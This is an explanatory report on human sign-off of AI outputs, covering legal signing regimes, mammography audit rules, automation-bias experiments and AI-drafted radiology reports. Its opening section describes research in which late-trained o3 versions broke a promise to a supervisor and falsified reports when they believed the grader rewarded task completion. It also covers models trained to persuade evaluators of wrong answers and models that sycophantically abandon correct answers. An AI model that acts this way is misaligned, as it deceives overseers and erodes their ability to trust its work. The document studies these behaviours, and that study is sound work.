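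In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used four intermediate versions from a single training run that included no safety training. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions as long as grader and developers agree, so the researchers had to create cases where the two conflicted. Telling the model directly what the grader favored might have alerted it to the test, so they conveyed this by training copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents.

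In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two goals. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a programming task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
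|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. Later versions more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of these other authorities disagreed, the results changed much less during training, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to any preference they had learned about.

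This is good evidence about one training run, although the trend was weaker on some kinds of task and most of the tasks were short. It is much less direct evidence about sign-off, because the grader was a program that scored code and the o3 versions were not finished products. If a drafting model had the same disposition, a hospital's style guide or a file of a doctor's past corrections might be enough to steer its drafts toward whatever wins approval. That is speculation, since Højmark and colleagues tested no human approvers.

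### Paid raters and legal approvers

Much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained, anonymous people who, Wen and colleagues note, may spend about a minute on a judgement. A legal approver usually has professional training, puts their name to the decision and may have to answer for it in court. The evaluators in the experiment fell between these two groups. They had relevant skills, passed a screening and earned more for being right, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the passages, and a mistake cost them a few dollars at most.

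The time limits probably matter a great deal. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the reading evaluators had to trust the argument to some extent. An approver can in principle take longer, but that advantage mostly disappears when the workload leaves them only a minute or two.

Like an approver, the programmers in the experiment could investigate. Running their own tests didn't keep them from being misled, because the model had been trained to pass tests of that kind. Investigation is more useful when it turns up evidence that the model could not have influenced, such as an older scan, a laboratory result or a conversation with the patient.

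Questioning a model is a poor way to check its output. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then contradicted each answer. Each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in between 13% and 27.5% of trials. If an approver wrongly questions a correct output, the model may agree with them instead of explaining why the output is right.

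Expertise should raise the detection rate, at least at first, but training adapts to whoever does the judging. Training a model on radiologists' approvals would reward mistakes that radiologists miss and give little reward for those that only a layperson would miss. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so their results can't show how much protection expertise gives. Their models were also small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A stronger model might make fewer errors but also give more convincing arguments for them.

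A legal approver is in a worse position than the paid evaluators in two respects. The evaluators lost nothing by rejecting an output, whereas a doctor who rejects a draft has to rewrite it. The evaluators also had much more reason to be suspicious than someone who signs drafts that are nearly always right, because about half of the answers in the reading task were wrong.

The comparison with sign-off also depends on approvals reaching the developer. Data volume is unlikely to be an obstacle. Wen and colleagues built their first reading proxy from 8,525 judgements, while Knowtex, which trains on clinicians' corrections, has data from more than a million signed visits. But many vendors may never see what happens to their drafts, and a model that isn't updated after purchase can't learn from the people who sign its work.

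A drafting model that was never trained on reviewers' approvals could still mislead them. The Chatbot Arena proxy contained only the general preferences of people chatting with AI, with no judgements of reading answers, yet evaluators approved many more wrong answers after training on it. Critics repaired this version of the experiment, so the original result may exaggerate the danger. But if a drafting model picks up persuasive habits from ordinary chatbot training, the sign-off rule didn't cause them and repealing it wouldn't remove them. The rule adds pressure to be persuasive only when the approvals it requires are used in training, or when they help decide which product a developer releases and a hospital buys.

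## What the law asks of the person who signs

How much the public can learn from a signature depends on what the signer had to do before signing and what they stand to lose if they are wrong. Three of the four regimes compared here are older than today's AI. In the US, they cover lawyers who sign court filings, executives who certify company accounts and engineers who seal drawings, often after someone else has done the drafting. The fourth, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is specific to AI. Other rules cover mammograms, insurance denials and automated credit decisions.

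| | What the signer attests | Work required first | Who may find an error later | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings (Rule 11) | The arguments have a basis in law and fact | A reasonable inquiry | Other parties' lawyers, the judge | Fines, costs, loss of the filing |
| Company accounts (Sarbanes-Oxley) | The report is accurate as far as they know | Reading it and evaluating internal controls | Auditors, regulators, whistle-blowers | Up to 20 years in prison |
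| Engineering drawings (responsible charge) | They directed the work | Direct control and supervision | Plan checkers, builders, accident investigators | Loss of licence, damages |
| High-risk AI (Article 14) | Usually nothing | Firms must make oversight possible | Regulators, people affected | Fines on firms |

### Court filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court must strike an unsigned filing unless the lawyer promptly signs it. By presenting a filing, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer must base this certification on knowledge and belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who believes a false statement can therefore still break the rule by not checking it properly.

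Judges have readily applied this to AI. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, an early case about invented citations, Castel (2023) saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but held that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role". Marum (2025), a bankruptcy judge, found that a lawyer who filed AI citations without checking them had certified that existing law supported her client's position when it did not.

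Some courts now spell out what a reasonable inquiry involves. LexBlog (2026) reports that since 1 June 2026, New York's state courts have let lawyers use AI without disclosing it but required them to verify independently that their filings contain no fabricated cases or other false information. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a stricter rule, quoted by NDNY-FCBA, that would have required lawyers to certify that a human had reviewed any AI-generated text for accuracy and approved it. The court dropped the proposal in 2024.

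An error in a court filing has a good chance of being caught, because the other side pays lawyers to look for weaknesses. Judges can also act without a request, as one did in a bankruptcy case reproduced by FindLaw, where no other party sought sanctions or responded. Rule 11 limits sanctions to what is enough to deter repetition. Before an opponent can ask the court for sanctions, the lawyer who signed has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

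### A motion with invented citations

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious US law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. Opposing lawyers told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). Nine days after the filing, the partner Andrew Dietderich apologised in Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), confirming that the errors included AI "hallucinations" and taking responsibility.

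The firm taught its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" in two training modules they had to complete before using generative AI. Its office manual also required them to check every citation independently. But the lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's general review of citations also missed the errors.

The letter lists corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the mistakes would look correct to anyone who didn't check the source. For example, the motion cited volume 503 of the bankruptcy reports for a real decision that is in volume 543. Some of the errors seem to have been human, and the letter doesn't distinguish them from the AI's.

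A local rule in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Adoption of Amendments to Local Bankruptcy Rules* (2024) already required the missing check. It provides that people who use such technology "must review and verify any computer-generated content". Approval was therefore necessary, and signers with a great deal to lose approved an output that was plausible but wrong. But the letter doesn't name the AI tool, and nothing in it suggests that anyone had optimised the tool for lawyers' approval.

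The motion also asked for some orders before the other side had a chance to respond. A judge who rules at that stage has to rely mostly on the signer, because the other side is the most likely to find an error and hasn't been heard yet.

Penalties vary widely. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a lawyer's brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and attributed false quotations to eight that did. A lawyer for another defendant noticed within two days. The first lawyer then filed more false citations, including one in his response to the judge's demand for an explanation. Judge Failla struck the filings and entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost the case.

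Three lawyers in Delaware broke conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him may have been fair, but it also lowers the risk of signing something without time to read it.

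### Company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify that they have "reviewed the report" and that, as far as they know, it contains no "untrue statement of a material fact". Under section 906, they must also certify that the report "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's finances.

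Because no executive can recheck every invoice behind a set of accounts, Section 302 also makes the two officers responsible for internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors before they reach the accounts. They must have evaluated these controls within the previous 90 days and must report their conclusions. For AI, the equivalent would be a hospital executive who certified every quarter how many of the AI's wrong drafts the radiologists were catching.

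An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine under section 906. If they do so wilfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. But officers who never suspected an error have committed no crime under this section, so the largest penalty in the table gives them little reason to check for one. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth and the first to stand trial under the section, blamed subordinates for the company's fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Rule 11 is stricter on this point, because a lawyer who should have checked cannot use ignorance as a defence.

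Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to repay certain bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. Courts have applied this even to officers who did nothing wrong themselves.

### Engineering drawings

US states license professional engineers, who put a seal on plans for structures such as bridges and buildings. The national council of licensing boards publishes model rules under which engineers may not seal any document "not prepared under their responsible charge". Its model law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work.

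This regime requires more involvement before the signature than the other three. An engineer who receives a finished design from a stranger and checks it carefully may not be allowed to seal it, because they didn't direct the work. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the rule requires something like involved interaction and forbids trivial monitoring. An engineer who sets the loads, chooses the layout and uses AI for the calculations would probably comply, while one who clicks "accept" on a complete AI design probably wouldn't.

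Under California's regulations, the engineer who signs must be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions made during the project. A persuasive AI output is little help with this, because the engineer has to explain the design without relying on how good it looks.

Some states require the engineer to direct the work from the start, but New York also accepts a thorough review of someone else's work. The engineer must then write an evaluation of that work and keep it for at least six years. An investigator can later use the evaluation to judge how closely the engineer reviewed the work.

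Building departments and contractors may find an error in a drawing before anyone gets hurt. If they don't, it may come to light when the structure fails. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineering firm had approved a steel fabricator's drawings in which a changed connection doubled the load on part of the structure. Missouri revoked the licences of both the engineer whose seal was on the plans and the project engineer who worked under him.

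### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes special duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. The full text of Article 14 appears in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025).

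The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
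- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most of Article 14 does not require sign-off in the sense used here. The overseer must be able to reject an output but doesn't have to sign or attest to anything, and the output can take effect without anyone's approval. Article 14 would allow an employer to let a system sort job applications by itself while someone watched over it, though other laws, such as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, might not.

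Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, is the exception. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

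The word "separately" is important. Suppose each checker catches half of all false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, a false match gets past both a quarter of the time. If the same resemblances fool them both, it gets past both half the time, and the second checker adds nothing. Two people who look at the same pair of similar faces, with the same high confidence score beside them, are probably closer to the second case.

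The Act sets no fine for the person who missed the error, but a firm that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

No firm has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

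Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new units of the same model. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Who has to counter automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act gives the duty concerning automation bias to the provider, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) compares the legal duties with the causes of the bias that psychologists have identified. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. Nobody fully controls whether an overseer is tired or conscientious.

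Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough for a provider to comply with Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nothing doesn't make it so. They also argue that deployers share the duty, since the "necessary" training and support under Article 26(2) should include whatever helps people resist automation bias. This seems sensible, but it is an interpretation, and the text mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties.

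Enforcement would be difficult even if courts agreed. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision can't prove that an overseer was biased. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or check the time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats a hiring system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Out of ten men and ten women, the system invites four men and three women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but an overseer might reasonably think that a difference of one person means very little. If the overseer approved the list, it would be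 hard to prove that automation bias was the cause.

Article 14 might also discourage providers from building outputs to be approved. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider worried about compliance could encourage people to overrule its system too often, for instance by displaying doubts about its outputs. Overseers would then reject some correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. Customers who prefer software that needs few corrections would give providers the opposite incentive, and those customers are already buying, while the fines are at least a year away.

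Some systems may escape Article 14 because the Act exempts certain uses that pose no significant risk. One of the conditions covers systems not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and promising human review can help them avoid the rules meant to make that review effective. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person can rely too heavily on a system that is only supposed to support them.

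### Green's criticism of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies, ranging from binding laws to official guidance. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stressed the official's freedom to overrule it, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green finds problems with all three approaches. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Freedom to overrule doesn't help much if people overrule the wrong outputs, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study tended to do. And the usual ways of making involvement meaningful, such as training and explanations of the output, haven't reliably enabled people to catch a machine's errors.

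Green's second criticism is that these policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty tools. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and the vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong. This would weaken the pressure on both to get the algorithm right, even if no one had optimised its outputs for approval. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review that justification.

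The evidence that people are poor overseers is strong, but it doesn't show that removing them would be better. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong far more often when no person had taken part. Green's proposal is more careful than some uses of his criticism, since it allows human oversight wherever an agency can show that it works. His survey covers only governments, and an official protected by a public employer may have less to fear from a mistake than a lawyer or engineer who signs in their own name.

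### Checklists and performance tests

An inspector could test compliance with Article 14 in two ways. Langer and colleagues describe a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. The inspector could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect its errors and overrule the right outputs.

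These methods can give opposite results because a checklist records what a firm has given its overseers, while a performance test measures how well they catch errors. Suppose two banks each give their overseers 100 test outputs, half of them wrong. At the first bank, everyone has a training certificate and a stop button, but the overseers reject 10 of the 50 wrong outputs and 10 of the 50 correct ones, so their discriminating power is zero. At the second, the training records are missing, but the overseers reject 40 wrong outputs and 5 correct ones, a discriminating power of 0.7. The first bank passes the checklist and the second fails it, although only the second bank's approvals are evidence that an output is correct.

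Sullivan & Cromwell would have done well on a checklist, because it had a written policy, mandatory training with tracked completion and a separate review of citations.

Performance tests also have weaknesses. Langer and colleagues warn that they are expensive, require expertise in psychology and may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often a firm should repeat them, for example after each update to the system. A test in which half of the outputs are wrong may overstate overseers' performance, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The tester also needs to know the right answers, which is easy when checking for invented citations but hard when judging whether a shortlist is fair.

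Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using a performance test only where the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but the first bank would never be tested, because its checklist result was clear. Testing a random sample of the firms that pass the checklist would catch some of these cases.

### Can liability make a signature informative?

The best reply to these criticisms is that a signature means more when the signer can be penalized for mistakes. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, note that liability compensates victims and deters carelessness, and that only people can feel the deterrent. Liability should also affect which software approvers choose. A lawyer who fears sanctions has reason to prefer a tool that links every citation to the original judgment over one that merely writes convincing briefs. If enough buyers think this way,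 developers who want their tools' outputs approved will also have to make them correct.

The threat becomes real when someone later discovers the error. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Orders like this give other people a reason to look for errors, even when the signer hasn't looked for them.

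But the threat works much better for some errors than for others. Suppose that half of all invented citations are discovered and that each discovery costs the signer $3,000, as in Delaware. Missing an invented citation then costs $1,500 on average, so a $10 check is worthwhile if more than one citation in 150 is invented. Now suppose that the AI cites a real case but subtly misrepresents it. If only one such error in 50 is discovered and the sanction is the same, missing one costs $60 on average. If reading the case properly takes $300 worth of the lawyer's time, the check isn't worthwhile even when the lawyer is certain that the error is there. These figures are hypothetical, except for the Delaware sanction, and they leave out reputation and professional duty. Still, the comparison suggests that a liable lawyer's signature is better evidence that the cases exist than that the brief describes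 them accurately.

Liability can also turn the approver into a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the machine's faults. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that current laws require a human to be present but don't ensure that this person can oversee the system. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver had been streaming a television show, but Htin sees that distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that almost always works.

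Htin proposes using negligence law against the firms as well. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. By that standard, a deployer who saved money by giving its approvers an unworkable task would be negligent, and a developer who sold a system that nobody could realistically check might be too. The people who design the work would then have a reason to make careful review possible.

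## Mammograms and the named interpreting physician

Liability gives people little reason to look for errors that would otherwise go undiscovered. US rules on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, address this problem by requiring every facility to compare its doctors' conclusions with the results of later biopsies.

### What the rule requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* for mammography set qualifications for doctors who interpret the images. New interpreters normally need a state licence, either specialist certification or at least three months of formal training, 60 hours of education in mammography, and 240 examinations read under supervision within the previous six months. After that, they must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months, or about nine a week. Anyone who falls short must read up to 240 examinations under supervision before working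 alone again.

For each examination, the facility must prepare a written report that gives an overall assessment, such as "Negative" or "Suspicious", and "the name of the interpreting physician who interpreted the mammogram". The section doesn't require that physician to sign, though it does require the physicist who surveys the equipment each year to produce a report that is "dated and signed". Radiologists in hospitals that take part in Medicare must sign under the separate regulation reproduced by FindLaw.

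Software can fill in a name automatically, so the name alone is weak evidence that anyone looked carefully. But a report is false if it names an interpreting physician who never saw the images. The section sets no minimum reading time and doesn't mention AI, so a doctor who glances at the images and agrees with the software has arguably interpreted them.

The 960-examination minimum also counts readings with and without AI alike, so meeting it doesn't show whether a doctor still reads well unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their centres introduced AI, they found a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared only the three months before and after, so something else may have caused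 the drop. Sánchez found no similar study of mammography.

### What the outcome audit reveals

Paragraph (f) of the rule requires an outcome audit at least once a year. The facility must follow up every positive mammogram and compare biopsy results with the physician's report. According to the FDA's *Important Information*, the audit must include three measures for each physician and for the facility as a whole:

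- positive predictive value, the percentage of patients with positive mammograms who receive a breast cancer diagnosis within a year
- cancer detection rate, the number of patients per 1,000 screened whom the physician flagged and who receive a diagnosis within a year
- recall rate, the percentage of screening mammograms after which the physician asks for more images

False alarms show up well in these figures because the patient comes back for more images or a biopsy, and the facility learns fairly soon that there was no cancer.

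Missed cancers are much harder to track. None of the measures counts a woman who is diagnosed with cancer after the physician called her mammogram negative. The facility must review her earlier images if the case becomes "known to the facility", but it may never learn of the diagnosis if she moves away or another hospital makes it. A slow-growing cancer might not be found for years.

A physician who misses many cancers will have a lower detection rate, but each physician finds too few cancers for this to show quickly. Suppose a good reader finds five cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms. At the legal minimum of 480 examinations a year, the good reader finds 2.4 cancers on average, and a reader who misses half of those finds 1.2. By chance, the good reader will find one or none in about three years out of ten, so a single year's audit isn't enough to distinguish the two. A facility that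 screens 20,000 women should find about 100 cancers, and a fall to 50 would be obvious. The audit could therefore expose an AI tool that misled everyone in a large facility much sooner than it could expose one careless doctor.

Paragraph (f) sets no minimum score. A designated physician must tell colleagues their results and record any follow-up action, but the paragraph doesn't require any follow-up. The FDA can order a further review if it believes poor quality is putting patients at risk.

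### Experiments with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether AI can mislead the people who read mammograms. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

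| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Minimum discriminating power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.06 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.28 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Radiologists must have rejected the suggestion if they gave the right category after a wrong suggestion, or a wrong category after a right one. The true values could be higher, because some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. Still, an inexperienced reader's agreement may have been almost worthless as evidence that the suggestion was right. Very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, did much better but still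 chose the wrong category in over half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap between the two middle columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A wrong category isn't always a missed cancer. Sánchez points out that there was no real AI product, nothing depended on the readings, and a tool in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. A lower error rate would mean fewer errors to catch, but it wouldn't necessarily make readers better at catching them.

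Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a real commercial product in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose many cases that the software got wrong, including 14 cancers that it missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The software's only error in these cases was failing to mark the cancer, and readers using it were more likely to pass the case as normal.

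False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases where the software marked a healthy breast, the readers' median rate of correctly clearing the patient rose from 21% to 39%. The study is small, and everyone read without AI first, so the order may have affected the results. But the US audit is worst at finding missed cancers, which makes the readers' poor performance on them more worrying.

### The Swedish screening trial

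These experiments focus on cases where the AI is wrong. Whether AI helps patients overall also depends on the far more common cases where it is right, and the best evidence on that comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez summarises the results.

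| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could easily be due to chance, but the trial established that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The measure matters because radiologists may have missed these cancers at screening. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient).

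The trial and the experiments are compatible, because a tool can make radiologists worse at catching its errors and still help them find more cancers overall. Suppose a tool marks 90 of 100 cancers, and the readers' sensitivity on the other ten falls by 32 percentage points, as in the UK study. They would miss about three more cancers among those ten, but a gain of about four points on the 90 marked cancers would more than offset that.

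MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, whereas the US rule requires only one. Doctors remained responsible for the final decision, so the trial is strong evidence for letting radiologists use AI, but it didn't test AI that clears patients by itself.

### The dispute in New York

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, chief executive of New York City's public hospital system, proposed something close to that. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel, if hospitals took on the "regulatory challenge". Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* describes his proposal, under which software would read the images first and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones. Katz expected major savings and better access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital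 with tight margins, called the idea a "game-changer".

David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, made the most specific argument, saying that for women not at high risk, a negative result from the network's AI is "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000". Most women who attend screening don't have cancer, so even a program that called every mammogram negative would rarely be wrong. At the rates in the standard arm of the Swedish trial, it would be wrong about 68 times in 10,000. Two radiologists read each image in that arm and still missed about 18 cancers per 10,000 women. If Lubarsky's figure counts missed cancers in the same way, the software misses far fewer than the radiologists did. But the figure leaves out high-risk women, and a shorter follow-up would also lower it, so the comparison is rough.

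Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, the radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, thought the technology wasn't ready and disputed the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Brunner said that radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing every radiologist would not fix its finances.

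Suhail's prediction is stronger than the evidence. In a study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Iris Chen and colleagues found that the few cancers their AI missed were commonly small, and concluded that radiologists "can likely trust low-risk AI results" in a yearly screening programme. But they were describing radiologists who still interpret the images, not software that works alone. Both sides have money at stake, since hospitals want lower costs and radiologists want to keep their jobs.

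Neither Radiology Business nor Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) identifies the rule that Katz wanted to change. One candidate is *X-ray screening; general requirements; mammography*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations. It states that "all mammographic images shall be interpreted by a qualified physician" and covers screening programmes that don't need an order for each patient. Repealing it would not be enough, because the federal rule would still require each report to name the physician who interpreted the mammogram.

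Katz's proposal would keep doctors involved in abnormal results, where errors come to light fairly quickly anyway, but not in negative ones, where errors may stay hidden. New York's existing checks wouldn't fill this gap. Screening programmes there must analyse missed cancers each year "where the data can be obtained", but they only have to include the analysis of false alarms in their annual report to the state.

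The proposal would also change the work left to radiologists. If the software sent them only one mammogram in ten, it would have to screen 9,600 for each radiologist to read the federal minimum of 960. Cancer would be much more common in the mammograms they read, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this kind of sorting may unconsciously change how readily they flag an abnormality.

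A facility could test the idea before any law changed. It could record the software's result for every mammogram, have radiologists read them all without seeing those results, and follow the women for several years. It could then count the cancers that radiologists found in mammograms the software had cleared, and the cancers that both missed.

### Biopsy results or radiologists' agreement

The law requires a physician's interpretation, and the experiments show that physicians can accept wrong outputs. There is much less evidence that anyone optimises detection software for physicians' agreement. Neither Taib and colleagues nor Dratsch and colleagues report software tuned this way, though they weren't investigating how companies train their products. Developers have a better target, because biopsies and later scans can show whether a marked area was cancer, whether or not the radiologist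 agreed with the software. Taib and colleagues used biopsy results and three years of follow-up to decide which outputs were wrong. Developers can train and test products on the same kind of data, but there is no equally simple test for AI-written report text.

Biopsy results still depend partly on the approver, because doctors usually order a biopsy only after someone has flagged an abnormality. If the radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, no biopsy is done, and a developer who treats the case as healthy will train the next version to miss similar cancers. Long follow-up reduces this problem, but it takes years and depends on finding out what happened to each woman.

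Developers also have to decide when the software should mark an area. In the UK study, it marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Raising the threshold would give readers fewer marks to check and fewer false alarms, but it would also leave more cancers unmarked.

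The researchers urge companies to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. A lower threshold would mark more cancers but also more healthy tissue, so doing both requires a more accurate model. Raising the threshold to reduce marks takes much less work. A hospital that compared products by reading time might prefer the one with fewer marks, and its annual audit could take years to reveal any additional missed cancers. The study documents no company or hospital making this choice.

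## Chest X-ray and CT reports drafted by AI

Nobody checks again most of what a chest X-ray report says about the heart, the lungs, the bones and any tubes in the patient, whereas a biopsy can show whether a mark on a mammogram was cancer. Medicare's signature rule requires approval in the US hospitals it covers. It is less clear whether anyone optimises the drafts for approval, or how often radiologists sign drafts that are wrong.

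### From the image to the signed report

In the basic workflow, which is used in Chicago, a model drafts the report from the images and a radiologist edits and signs it. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues built such a system for an experiment with chest CT scans, which show the body in cross-section (*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, 2024). The system opens the scan alongside the draft, highlights text that describes an abnormality, and records when the radiologist opens and signs each report.

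Even without AI, radiologists often start from a template that describes a normal chest line by line, and they change whatever doesn't fit the patient. If they miss an abnormality, the template's statement that the area is normal stays in the report. An AI draft instead describes the particular patient, which gives the radiologist some reason to believe it.

Each step can leave data behind.

| Step | Data | What a developer could learn from it |
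|---|---|---|
| The model writes a draft | The draft and the model's version | What the model proposed |
| The radiologist edits it | Words changed, time spent | Which drafts needed work |
| The radiologist signs | Final text, name, time of signing | Which wording the radiologist accepted |
| The patient's care continues | Later scans, operations, biopsies | Whether the report was right |

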